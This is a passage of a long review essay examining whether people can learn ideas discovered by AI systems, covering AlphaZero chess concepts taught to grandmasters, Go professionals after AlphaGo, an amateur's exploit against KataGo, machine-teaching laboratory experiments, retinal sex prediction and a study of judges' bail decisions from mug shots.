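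In the second published puzzle for this concept, which looks quite different, White quietly moves the queen to d2 and, several moves later, sacrifices a pawn by pushing it to b4, although White's king is on the same file, at b1. This gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster missed this plan too. After studying AlphaZero's lines, the player explained that the queen move keeps a black knight out of e4, protects f4 and puts the queen on a better square if White later plays b4, but called the b4 idea "not natural". The player's score on this concept rose from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four.

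### Whether the players learned or only adapted

The study had only four players and no control group, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone why they rose. Practice is an unlikely explanation, because these players have solved chess puzzles since childhood and another dozen would hardly make them stronger. More likely, they learned what kind of answer the experimenters were looking for. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster knows that the obvious move is often wrong and that a quiet or strange-looking one may be right. Strong players seriously consider only a handful of moves in most positions, so ruling out the most natural one could raise a score considerably.

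Schut and colleagues recognise that seeing the solutions may have helped players simply by prompting them to look for non-obvious ideas. They reply that top players do this all the time, so such a hint should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. This is reasonable, but the same players had solved only a quarter of the puzzles before they saw any solutions. Their usual habit of looking for non-obvious ideas was evidently not enough, and a stronger prompt to do so might have helped.

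Chance could also have contributed to the gains. The puzzles were divided at random between the first and third phases, so the later ones may have been easier. Nearly half the total gain, 5 puzzles out of 11, came from the player who had solved none at first and could not have done worse. If each player had been equally likely to improve or decline, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles must give at least about 0.32. The average gain is more than two and a half times that minimum, so it may well still be significant, but by a much smaller margin. The calculation also treats the 13 concepts as separate pieces of evidence, although only four people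 took part.

Schut and colleagues gave their student network a control, a copy trained on random positions, but they had no control for the grandmasters. Because each player studied different concepts, they could quite easily have tested each player on some of the concepts that only the others had studied. If a player improved just as much on those, the cause would be a general change in approach. Improvement limited to the concepts the player had studied would be good evidence of learning. The prototypes are public, so somebody could still run this test with other strong players. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

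### Whether a correct move shows a grasped concept

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's solution, so a player could score with a lucky guess or for a reason unrelated to the concept. There can be more than one good reason to play a move, as with the bishop move. The players wrote down their thoughts, but Schut and colleagues withheld the individual solutions to protect privacy, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind most of the correct moves.

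The Lichess post raises the opposite problem. Its writer thinks that strong players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject the move because they miss something important a few moves later. AlphaZero calculates better than they do, so a grandmaster's failure may be due more to calculation than to a missing concept. The queen sacrifice fits this explanation well. Provoking a pawn weakness is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues agree, and so is giving up a queen for two smaller pieces. The hard part is seeing that the first makes the second possible.

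If the blogger is right, low scores before the teaching exaggerate how much the players had to learn. But studying AlphaZero's lines for a dozen or so puzzles is unlikely to have improved anyone's general ability to calculate, so this objection does less to explain the gains. The players may have gained a better sense of which lines are worth calculating, which chess players would ordinarily count as part of understanding a position. This skill is close to what Stuart calls pragmatic understanding, because they acquired it through effort and can use it without stating a general principle.

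The players could explain individual moves. The comment on the queen move to d2 gives reasons for the move and describes what it prepares, which is what Hills asks of someone who understands why. It is less clear that anyone grasped the concept meant to connect the puzzles. Schut and colleagues describe it as using an opponent's weaknesses for longer-term aims, often by improving the position of a piece. They wrote this description themselves and warn that it may not capture the whole idea. They also say it is unclear exactly what the bishop and queen puzzles have in common.

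One possible reason is that the concept is real but has no name. Schut and colleagues observe that any description in ordinary language will sound like existing ideas, and that a new concept may need a new word. Another possibility is that the vector partly represents something much more general. The method finds a direction that scores higher along the chosen line than along a rejected one, and AlphaZero's chosen lines are by definition the ones it rates as more promising. A direction that roughly meant "White's prospects are improving" could therefore satisfy many of the inequalities without representing any particular plan. Student networks trained on a concept's prototypes also improved more on random positions than networks trained on random positions did, which suggests that the prototypes taught some general chess skill. The filters should remove the crudest cases, because human games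 also contain positions in which one side's prospects improve, but they don't guarantee that each remaining vector represents a single idea.

Schut and colleagues tried to explain their concepts further by drawing a graph that links them to concepts people had already labelled. The concept behind these two puzzles was related to gaining space and recapturing material. Knowing this gives a player some idea of where to look, but it would not lead anyone to the move b4.

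### What the filters leave out

If the teachability filter removes the ideas that are hard to learn, then success with the remaining ones is weak evidence that people can learn AlphaZero's knowledge as a whole. But many of the rejected vectors represented familiar concepts or fitted only one position, and the filter also required a student that did not already prefer the teacher's moves, so the rejections do not show that 97.6 per cent of what AlphaZero knows is beyond people.

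The filter also doesn't measure what people can learn. The student is an earlier version of the same network, with the same structure and much of the same training. It may easily learn a pattern from examples that mean nothing to a person, and it cannot use a verbal hint that would help a person at once. All 13 concepts had passed the filter, yet the grandmasters' scores did not rise on five of them. Some of those failures are probably bad luck, since each concept had only four test puzzles, but there is no reason to think that people and the network find the same things easy.

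Other choices also favoured success. The search considered only concepts that a single sparse direction can represent. Schut and colleagues also chose elite players because they suspected that only people at the limits of human knowledge could take in ideas just beyond it. Weaker players might need a different kind of teaching. But the players had little time and could not check how AlphaZero would respond to the moves they preferred. Schut and colleagues think more time and this kind of interaction could have deepened the players' understanding. The study therefore gives some evidence that people can learn certain machine-found ideas, but no estimate of how many.

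### Later work

Outsiders cannot repeat the extraction exactly because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) adapts the comparison of good and inferior lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. The paper uses a second network to separate Leela's activations into features. Its code is public, so other researchers can check which concepts the method finds.

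*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines how far a chess program's ideas carry over to unfamiliar positions. It notes that Schut and colleagues studied only standard chess. It tests a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, on both standard chess and Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The network's rating is about 2750 in standard chess but drops close to amateur level in Chess960, so it evidently depends heavily on familiar arrangements. Chess960 would also be a demanding test of whether people who had studied AlphaZero's concepts could apply them to unfamiliar positions, since they could rely less on remembered patterns.

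Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, score a verbal explanation of a move by whether the idea it describes carries over to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly badly when asked to explain a move, because they often described superficial features of the board. Press and Golubev then had the same models look for properties that appear in one continuation and not in the other, similar to the comparison that Schut and colleagues made with activations. For example, this method let a model explain how a move that Viswanathan Anand played against Magnus Carlsen in 2019 differed from the one Stockfish preferred. The average score nearly tripled, and the method also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi. Such explanations could give players a statement of what their puzzles have in common, which the four grandmasters did not have.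 A high score shows that the wording generalises, but only a test with players can show whether reading it helps them find better moves.

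## Go players after AlphaGo, and laboratory tests of machine teaching

The grandmaster study showed what four chess players could learn from AlphaZero in a short time. Go provides evidence about a whole profession, because strong programs arrived suddenly and databases hold decades of professional games from before and after. Laboratory experiments use much simpler ideas, but they can include the comparison groups that the grandmaster study lacked.

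### Professional play before and after 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, by four games to one. AlphaGo's most famous move, in the second game, was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn as children to play this type of move on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. According to Silver, players now consider the move reasonable and have made it part of their knowledge of the game.

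Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined whether professionals had actually become better. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they had KataGo, a program far stronger than any professional, choose its own move and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The score was

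decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo puts the chance of winning at 54 per cent after its own move and 51 per cent after the player's, the player scores 97, which is 100 minus the difference. A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move at which it differs from every earlier game in the database, so a game that first differs at move 10 scores 50.

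The quality of players' decisions had hardly changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier, although the growing number of recorded games makes it harder to play something new. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points on average, and novel moves by about 1.1. Novel moves had typically been 0.6 points worse than other moves before AlphaGo, but were only about 0.1 points worse afterwards. The gains add up, because a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. Even so, Scientific American notes that the improvement may not be enough for people to beat the best programs consistently.

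This evidence is observational, because there was no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. But after such a long flat period, it is hard to think of another cause that would have taken effect at just that time.

### Seeing the moves, or seeing the alternatives

After the Lee match, professionals had a handful of AlphaGo's games to study, and DeepMind published more in 2017. These games showed what AlphaGo played, but not how it would have answered other moves. From late 2017, players could run open-source programs such as Leela Zero on their own computers. With suitable software, they could see an estimated chance of winning for each promising move and the continuation the program predicted.

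*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) used 1.3 million moves by professional players to study how people learn from a program whose workings are hidden. A related preprint by the same researchers, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), concluded that players learned once they could observe the program's reasoning and not just its actions. The essayist Karlsson, who discusses the 2021 study, dates the change to about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, around when Leela Zero appeared.

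The timing suggests that the published games alone had little effect. The open programs let a professional ask about any position, test her own ideas and play as often as she liked, all of which became possible at once. Some of the delay may also have been the ordinary time it takes to absorb a new style. These causes can't be separated using a single sequence of events.

"Reasoning" is also a rather strong word for what the programs display. A player sees numbers and lines of play, and has to work out for herself why one line is better. But Go professionals, unlike the chess grandmasters, could ask what would happen after the moves they preferred, which helps a player find out why a move works.

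### What copying can explain

Copying a program's moves probably explains much of the improvement in the opening. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 749,190 moves and found that quality improved most early in the game, while players' moves also came closer to the program's suggestions. Silver describes something similar in corner play, where professionals now study sequences that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, found for itself. It had first rediscovered the standard sequences that people had refined over centuries, then discarded some of them in favour of its own.

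Shin and colleagues tested whether copying could explain all of the improvement. When they removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, they found that the remaining moves had also improved. They then looked later in the game, because by move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer match any previous game, and nobody can memorise the best move for every new position. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50, and for moves made immediately after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

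Players might also have been repeating ideas from programs, which were new only in human games. To check this, Shin and colleagues added to their data 600,000 moves from games that a program played against itself. They dated these moves just before AlphaGo's victory, so that any human move that repeated one of the program's sequences would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

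These tests make it very unlikely that players only memorised whole openings. They are weaker evidence against copying on a smaller scale, because a player can use a memorised corner sequence even when the whole-board position is new. When a player's move differs from KataGo's first choice, the player may also have learned it from another program.

A player may also have copied a rule of thumb. Teachers used to warn against invading an opponent's corner very early, because it lets the opponent build a strong wall facing the centre. Programs often invade early, and professionals now do too. Someone who has merely adopted the habit will play better on average, but a player who understands the invasion can say when the wall is worth more than the corner.

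The score cannot distinguish these two players. The 2020 preprint contains an unintended example of this. Its second study applied the researchers' measure of adaptation to a professional match in which a player had cheated by using a program. A cheat who reads her moves off a screen approaches the program's standard without learning anything. Shin and colleagues' data therefore show that professionals make better decisions in unfamiliar positions, which is a kind of transfer, but not how many of them could explain those decisions.

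### An amateur who beat the programs

In early 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat the Go programs KataGo and Leela Zero with a strategy he had learned by studying another program's games. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues had trained the program he studied to find weaknesses in KataGo. It was not generally strong, and ordinary amateurs could beat it.

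The attacking program let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounded the ring while also playing elsewhere on the board. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. A competent human opponent would have noticed much earlier.

Pelrine passed a demanding transfer test. He had to set up the ring in new positions each game, and he succeeded against a program other than the one the method was designed to beat. He could also explain the capture in ordinary Go terms, but the researchers had only tentative explanations for why the networks misjudge rings. A person can therefore understand a strategy well enough to win with it while knowing little about why it works against the opponent.

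His victories also show that KataGo, which Shin and colleagues used to judge human moves, can be badly wrong. The kind of position it misjudged hardly ever arises between professionals, so these errors are unlikely to have affected the study's results much.

### Michie's criterion

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) uses three definitions that the British computer scientist Donald Michie published in 1988. In weak machine learning, a program's predictions improve as it receives more data. Strong machine learning also requires the program to state what it has learned in symbols that people can read. Ultra-strong machine learning further requires the program to teach this to people, who must then perform better than people who have studied only the data.

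*Learning to Play* (2026) classes AlphaGo as weak by this standard because the program offers no hypothesis or explanation. The professionals' improvement doesn't change that, since they had to work out the lessons themselves. But it shows that people can learn from a program that fails even the strong criterion.

Michie's proposal assumed a "human window", his term for the range of descriptions that suit human memory and reasoning. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) points out that he gave no way to measure whether a description falls within it. The ultra-strong criterion is easier to test, because the test needs only two groups and a set of new problems.

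### A rule that students could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues ran such a test in 2016 with 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all with a good background in logic and programming. The students saw facts about invented substances with two-letter names, linked by two relations, and examples of pairs that were and were not "exothermic". The chemistry disguised a family tree, in which the two relations stood for "father of" and "mother of", and "exothermic" stood for "grandparent of".

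A program called Metagol had learned four rules from the examples. Under each rule, one substance was exothermic with a second if a link led from the first to a third substance and another link led from the third to the second. Each link could be either of two kinds, which gave four rules.

One group of 22 students first tried to find the concept themselves. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and only one was right. The group then answered seven questions about the concept, read Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task before seeing the rules, so that both groups spent comparable effort.

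| Students | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 1.76 |
| The same students after reading the rules | 5.24 |
| Students who saw the rules without first trying to find them | 4.33 |

The averages for the first group leave out the student who had found the concept. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not statistically significant, so trying first may not have mattered. Muggleton and colleagues describe the result as the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

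The gap between 1.76 and the other scores probably exaggerates how much the rules helped. Five of the seven questions asked whether a statement about two substances was true, and a student who guessed on all five would get 2.5 right on average. Since 1.76 is below that, some students evidently gave up instead of guessing. The rules still helped considerably, because both groups scored well above 2.5 after reading them.

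A more serious limitation is that all the students already understood the concept under another name. They failed to find it because it was disguised, whereas a machine-found idea may be unfamiliar in any form. Applying four written rules to a list of facts is also closer to following the rules than to understanding why they work.

Another experiment, with 78 Osnabrück students, suggests that understanding may also involve recognising a concept. The students read rules for family relationships, often with meaningless labels, then answered questions and tried to name the relationship. Those who recognised "grandparent" averaged 6.56 out of 7 on the questions, compared with 5.04 for those who gave a wrong name. For "ancestor", whose definition refers back to itself, the averages were 5.75 and 3.08. Recognising a concept may make the questions easier, but Muggleton and colleagues accept that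 students who were better at the questions may also have been better at naming.

They also tested whether an invented intermediate concept helps. A definition of "great-grandparent" needs eight rules without the concept "parent", but only three with it. The shorter version helped only in the hardest condition, and the evidence for that was marginal. A program may introduce a concept that makes its theory much shorter, but people don't necessarily benefit if they have to work out what the concept means.

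### When a correct explanation does harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues asked whether a correct explanation could make people worse at a task. They began with noughts and crosses, testing undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited online. Explanations had no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the pupils seemed overwhelmed by the information.

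The researchers therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The squares are rearranged so that players cannot look for a line.

A program called MIPlain learned a strategy in terms of "pairs". A player has a pair when she holds two places in a winning set of three and the third is empty. Participants answered 15 questions, practised on nine and then answered another 15. During practice everyone saw which moves were correct, and half also saw MIPlain's rules, put into words and illustrated on the board.

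The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group. Ai and colleagues selected people with middling initial scores, to exclude those who already played well or could not use the interface.

| Player can win in | MIPlain's rule | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One move | Complete a set of three | No clear benefit |
| Two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Better than practice alone |
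| Three moves | Make one pair so that, once the opponent has blocked it, a two-move win remains | Scores fell |

People can easily see why the two-move rule helps. The opponent can block only one pair and has no pair of their own that threatens a win, so the player completes the other pair. Someone who understands this no longer has to imagine every reply. The three-move rule is just as correct, but a person must keep much more in mind to use it.

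### The cognitive window

To explain these results, Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window" with two limits, one on learning a rule and one on using it. They defined the effect of an explanation as

E = average score with the explanation − average score after practice alone,

so an explanation is harmful if E is negative.

Ai and colleagues measured how hard a theory is to learn by counting the possible theories of the same size. If m is the number of rule patterns, p the number of basic concepts and j the largest number of conditions in a rule, there are about mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ possible theories with n rules. In the Island Game, m was 4 and p and j were both 2, so each additional rule multiplied the number by 32. Participants' written descriptions suggested that people recruited online could cope with about two rules, or 1,024 possible theories, and a group of students with about four,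 or roughly a million. MIPlain's three-move strategy amounts to seven rules, or about 34 billion possible theories. Ai and colleagues predict harm whenever a theory exceeds its learners' limit.

The limit on using a rule depends on how much a person must keep in mind, estimated by adding up the symbols involved at each step of applying it. A rule can help only if its total is clearly lower than the total for solving the problem from first principles. The two-move rule meets this condition because counting pairs takes less effort than working through the opponent's replies. The one-move rule does not, because it amounts to looking for a winning move, which the player would do anyway.

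The window is a useful idea, but the evidence for it is thin. Ai and colleagues call it a conjecture, and they estimated the learning limit from the same experiment whose results it was meant to explain. The harm appeared for one type of position in one game. When they repeated the test with students, only nine remained in the main analysis, seven with explanations and two without, and the decline was not significant. The later questions were also rotated and flipped versions of the earlier ones, so they were a fairly easy test of transfer.

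Participants recruited online wrote few good descriptions of two-move wins. In the group with explanations, 2 of 37 descriptions were good, compared with 1 of 33 in the other group. Most people whose play had improved evidently could not explain the strategy well. No one in any group described a three-move win well. Ai and colleagues think people absorbed only part of the rule for three-move wins. If so, a player may have remembered to make a pair but forgotten why, which could easily be worse than having no rule.

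### Passing a machine's strategy down the generations

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could preserve a machine's idea after the machine was gone. They recruited 1,155 participants online and paid them partly according to their scores.

The task was to make ten moves through a network of 12 nodes. Taking a link added or subtracted points, and participants could see only the links leading from their current node. The obvious approach was to keep taking links worth 200, which earned at most 2,000. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 to reach a part of the network with links worth 400, then take seven of those for a total of 2,650.

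People dislike losses, so they usually never discovered what came after them. A small neural network, trained by trial and error, found the best strategy in about five minutes. Like the people, it was shown only the next links, and it did no explicit planning, but it could train on far more networks. It also settled on the obvious approach at first and dropped it only later.

Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and all other players were human. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one as a demonstrator, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. She watched the demonstrator solve a network, repeated the moves, tried the same network alone and received feedback.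 After four rounds, she solved four new networks, and her solutions became the demonstrations for the next generation.

Only one of the 600 participants in the all-human populations found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that started with machines, 90 per cent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. The strategy lasted to the final generation in nine of these 15 populations and disappeared from the other six. A chain of demonstrators linked every player in the final generation to a machine.

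A population counted as having kept the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so one successful person in eight was enough. The averages over all players better show how widely the strategy spread. In the first generation after the machines, players in machine-started populations scored an average of 405 points more than those in all-human populations. By the last generation, the advantage was 229 points. The gap narrowed mostly because the all-human average rose from about 1,480 to about 1,590, though the machine-started average also fell from about 1,890 to about 1,810.

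The best evidence of understanding comes from what people wrote. Before watching a demonstrator, fewer than 3 per cent of participants in the later generations mentioned deliberately taking losses. Afterwards, about 40 per cent did in the machine-started populations and 2 per cent in the others. One participant described the strategy and also gave the reason for it, which is that losses on the first three moves put a player in a position to gain 400 on each of the other seven. Nobody passed these descriptions on, so each person had to infer the strategy from the demonstrator's moves.

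### Three conditions for a lasting discovery

According to Brinkmann and colleagues, a strategy discovered by a machine can change how people solve problems if it is non-trivial, learnable and clearly advantageous. People would find a trivial strategy themselves, cannot pass on one they cannot learn, and have no reason to learn from a demonstrator whose advantage they cannot see.

A computer simulation supported the last point. The simulated machines were 1,000 times as likely as the simulated people to discover the best strategy in a task. When each learner copied the best of five demonstrators, strategies that people almost never found could survive to the final generation. When learners chose demonstrators at random, almost none of the machines' contribution survived.

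The researchers needed ten rounds of pilot studies to find a task that met the conditions. In the first round, participants could not repeat the winning strategy even after seeing it. In the second, they also received it in writing, and only 4 out of 10 could repeat it. After the researchers simplified the networks, most people could learn the strategy, but the task was still unsuitable because some found it without help. The researchers then hid the unexplored links and changed the networks again. In the last pilot, 9 of 20 participants copied the strategy without a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that some ideas are hard to find but possible to learn, but it does not measure how common such ideas are.

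The results are also harder to interpret because Brinkmann and colleagues discarded the roughly 9 per cent of networks in which always choosing the best immediate reward did better than seeking losses. Such networks had confused people in a pilot. In every remaining network, a participant could do well by taking a loss whenever she saw one, without understanding why losses paid off. The discarded networks would have been a good way to test for that understanding, because someone who had it could have recognised when losses would not pay off.

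### Improvement without understanding

An earlier experiment shows that a technique can improve from one generation to the next while people's understanding of it does not. Maxime Derex, who also worked on the study with Brinkmann, published it with other colleagues in 2019. They gave participants a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a sloping track as quickly as possible. Each person had five attempts, and the next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds before starting.

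Two things affect the wheel's speed. It turns more easily when the weights are close to the centre, and it starts faster when they are placed so that their combined weight helps turn it. Derex and colleagues tested understanding by showing people pairs of wheels and asking which would be faster. Over five generations the wheels became faster, but people's answers did not improve. They had kept arrangements that worked and made small changes to them, without learning why those arrangements worked.

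The chains in this experiment had no machine, but the same process could preserve a machine's discovery. People chose demonstrators by their scores in Brinkmann's experiment and kept wheels by their speeds in Derex's, and they could do either without knowing why the strategy or wheel worked. That a strategy survives for several generations is therefore poor evidence that anyone understands it. Go professionals may also keep a program's opening because it wins. The written descriptions distinguish Brinkmann's participants from people who had only copied, and more than half of those who had learned in the machine-started populations did not mention the losses.

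In a second set of chains, Derex and colleagues let each person also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Understanding still did not improve overall. The theories were often correct but usually dealt with only one of the two factors. People who inherited such a theory explored less, concentrating on that factor and learning less about the other.

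## Signals that image classifiers found and people had missed

The people who adjusted Derex's wheels could at least see the weights they were moving. An image classifier, a network trained to sort pictures into categories, can rely on a property of the pictures that nobody has noticed. Researchers then know that the property exists, but not what it is. They may name it without anyone learning to see it reliably, and people who can both name it and see it may still not know why it is there.

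Researchers usually score such classifiers by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. The photographs show the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels that branch out from it, and the fovea (the small pit that gives us sharp vision). Doctors could not tell a patient's sex from these photographs and had little reason to try.

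Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017; journal publication 2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a network at Google on about 1.8 million images. They were mainly interested in risk factors for heart disease, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, but the network also predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. Saliency maps highlighted the optic disc in 78 per cent of the samples and the blood vessels in 71 per cent. The maps suggest where to look but don't identify the relevant feature. A highlighted vessel might matter because of its width, its colour or the way it branches.

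*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a second network, which clinicians built without writing code. It reached an AUC of 0.93. On photographs from a different hospital, it predicted sex correctly for 85 per cent of healthy eyes but only 69 per cent of eyes with foveal disease, so the fovea probably matters to the prediction too.

### From a classifier to things one can measure

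In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to identify the difference. They used pictures of a network's workings to form hypotheses, which they then tested on the retinas.

The researchers first trained their own network on about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes. They made saliency maps and also repeatedly altered photographs to raise the network's score for "male" or for "female". The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. In the "female" versions, the disc faded. The researchers concluded that vessels and disc might both be more prominent in men. From this they made 14 specific predictions, including that men's vessels have more branches and that the ring around the disc is darker in men.

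The researchers then measured these properties in 100 photographs that they had not used for the network. Nine of the 14 predictions held up, and five of those nine held up again in another 400 photographs. The table gives the difference between men and women for some of the measurements, as a fraction of the ordinary variation between people (the standard deviation).

| Measurement | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed |
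|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel cover in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Darkness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

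Differences that stand out in a small sample usually shrink in a larger one, and without the second test the researchers would have reported several that were not real. Even the confirmed differences are small. For example, men had 349 branching points on average and women 333. Two of the five differences barely reached statistical significance. The 500 photographs also came from 367 patients, so some people were counted more than once, which makes the results look slightly more certain than they are.

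The measurements probably also miss much of what the best classifiers use. Delavari and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.73 on one set of test photographs and 0.66 on another. Poplin and colleagues reached 0.97 with about 540 times as many images. None of the five confirmed differences involves the fovea, although the clinicians' network did much worse when the fovea was diseased.

### Learning to see the difference

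Delavari and colleagues also tested whether people could learn to use these differences. First, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs looked at 100 pairs of images, each with one from a man and one from a woman, and tried to pick the man's. They then trained for about 15 minutes, reading illustrated descriptions of the differences and practising on 50 pairs with feedback after each one. Finally, they repeated the first test, without feedback.

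| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

This is a clear and rapid improvement. Because each question was a choice between a man's eye and a woman's, the scores can be compared directly with an AUC. The participants did about as well as the network whose signal they were learning, but they beat chance by only about a third as much as Poplin and colleagues' network did.

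It is less clear that the named differences caused the improvement. The largest confirmed difference, in the number of branching points, would let someone who counted perfectly pick the correct eye in about 58 per cent of pairs, assuming that the counts are roughly normally distributed. The participants did better than that without counting anything. They may have combined several clues, or the 50 practice pairs may have taught them something that nobody had put into words. The study had no group that practised with feedback but never read the descriptions, which would have helped to settle this. Scores also fell once the practice ended, perhaps because the practice pairs were easier or because some of the skill depended on constant feedback.

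Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar's study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to require long experience. After the researchers identified and explained a simple distinguishing feature, novices soon did as well as the professionals. In both cases the difficulty seems to have been knowing what to look at, so naming the feature clearly can save a great deal of practice, even for people who understand the subject poorly.

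But neither the name nor the skill explains why men's vessels appear to branch more. Earlier studies had found that men's and women's retinas differ in thickness and blood flow, but nobody has shown that these differences are the cause. A computer program traced the vessels, so the count may be higher partly because men's vessels show up more clearly in photographs. A trained ophthalmologist can say that an eye with many branches is probably a man's, but she can't say whether a particular disease or a different camera would make her wrong. The skill has also had little influence on the field so far. *Evolution of Oculomics*, a recent review of research on what the eye reveals about health, still describes age and sex as things that human experts cannot tell from retinal scans.

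### Which faces judges send to jail

The network in the retinal studies predicted a fact about the patient, but in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used one to predict judges' decisions. In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected 51,751 such cases from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed about 23 per cent of defendants.

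A model that used the charge, the criminal record, age, gender and the police photograph, or mug shot, predicted the judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.780. A network that received only the mug shot reached 0.625. Measured from the 0.5 that guessing would give, the face therefore accounts for

(0.625 − 0.5) ÷ (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6 per cent

of what the full model could predict. By another common measure, the share of variation explained, the figure is about 27 per cent. The quarter of defendants with the highest predictions from their faces were jailed 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. Being arrested for a violent crime made a difference of only 4.8 points.

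Known prejudices did not explain most of the network's predictions. Gender, age, race, skin tone and four traits from the psychology of faces (attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness), together with people's own guesses about whom a judge would jail, accounted for only about 22 per cent of the variation. When people were shown pairs of mug shots matched for gender, race and age, they picked the jailed defendant 51.4 per cent of the time, barely above chance, even with feedback and a small payment for each correct answer.

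### Morphing a face and naming the difference

Showing people real mug shots doesn't help much, because any two faces differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the prediction. Saliency maps don't help much either. The one Ludwig and Mullainathan made for a network that estimates age highlighted nearly the whole face, because almost every part of a face changes with age.

They therefore changed one face at a time. They calculated how to alter an image so that the predicted chance of jail would rise fastest, made a small change of that kind and repeated the process hundreds of times. This follows a direction through a space of images, much as the AlphaZero researchers represented a chess concept by a direction through a space of activations. But most combinations of pixels are not faces, and following the prediction alone soon produces an image that no longer looks like one. To prevent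 this, they trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial mug shots and another learns to distinguish them from real ones, so that the first network's images become more and more realistic. They then moved only through images that the first network could produce. This produced two faces that look like the same person, but with a predicted chance of jail of 13 per cent for one and 41 per cent for the other.

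Fifty-four people recruited online each saw 50 such pairs and had to pick the face with the higher prediction. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right about 67 per cent of the time. When asked to describe the difference, nearly 40 per cent mentioned how tidy or well-groomed the person looked.

Ludwig and Mullainathan then looked for a difference other than grooming. They matched each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same grooming rating, trained a new network on the matched cases and made new morphs. A new group of 52 viewers mostly described a second feature, which the researchers call "heavy-faced", meaning a wider, rounder or puffier face. Judges were more likely to release well-groomed defendants and heavy-faced ones.

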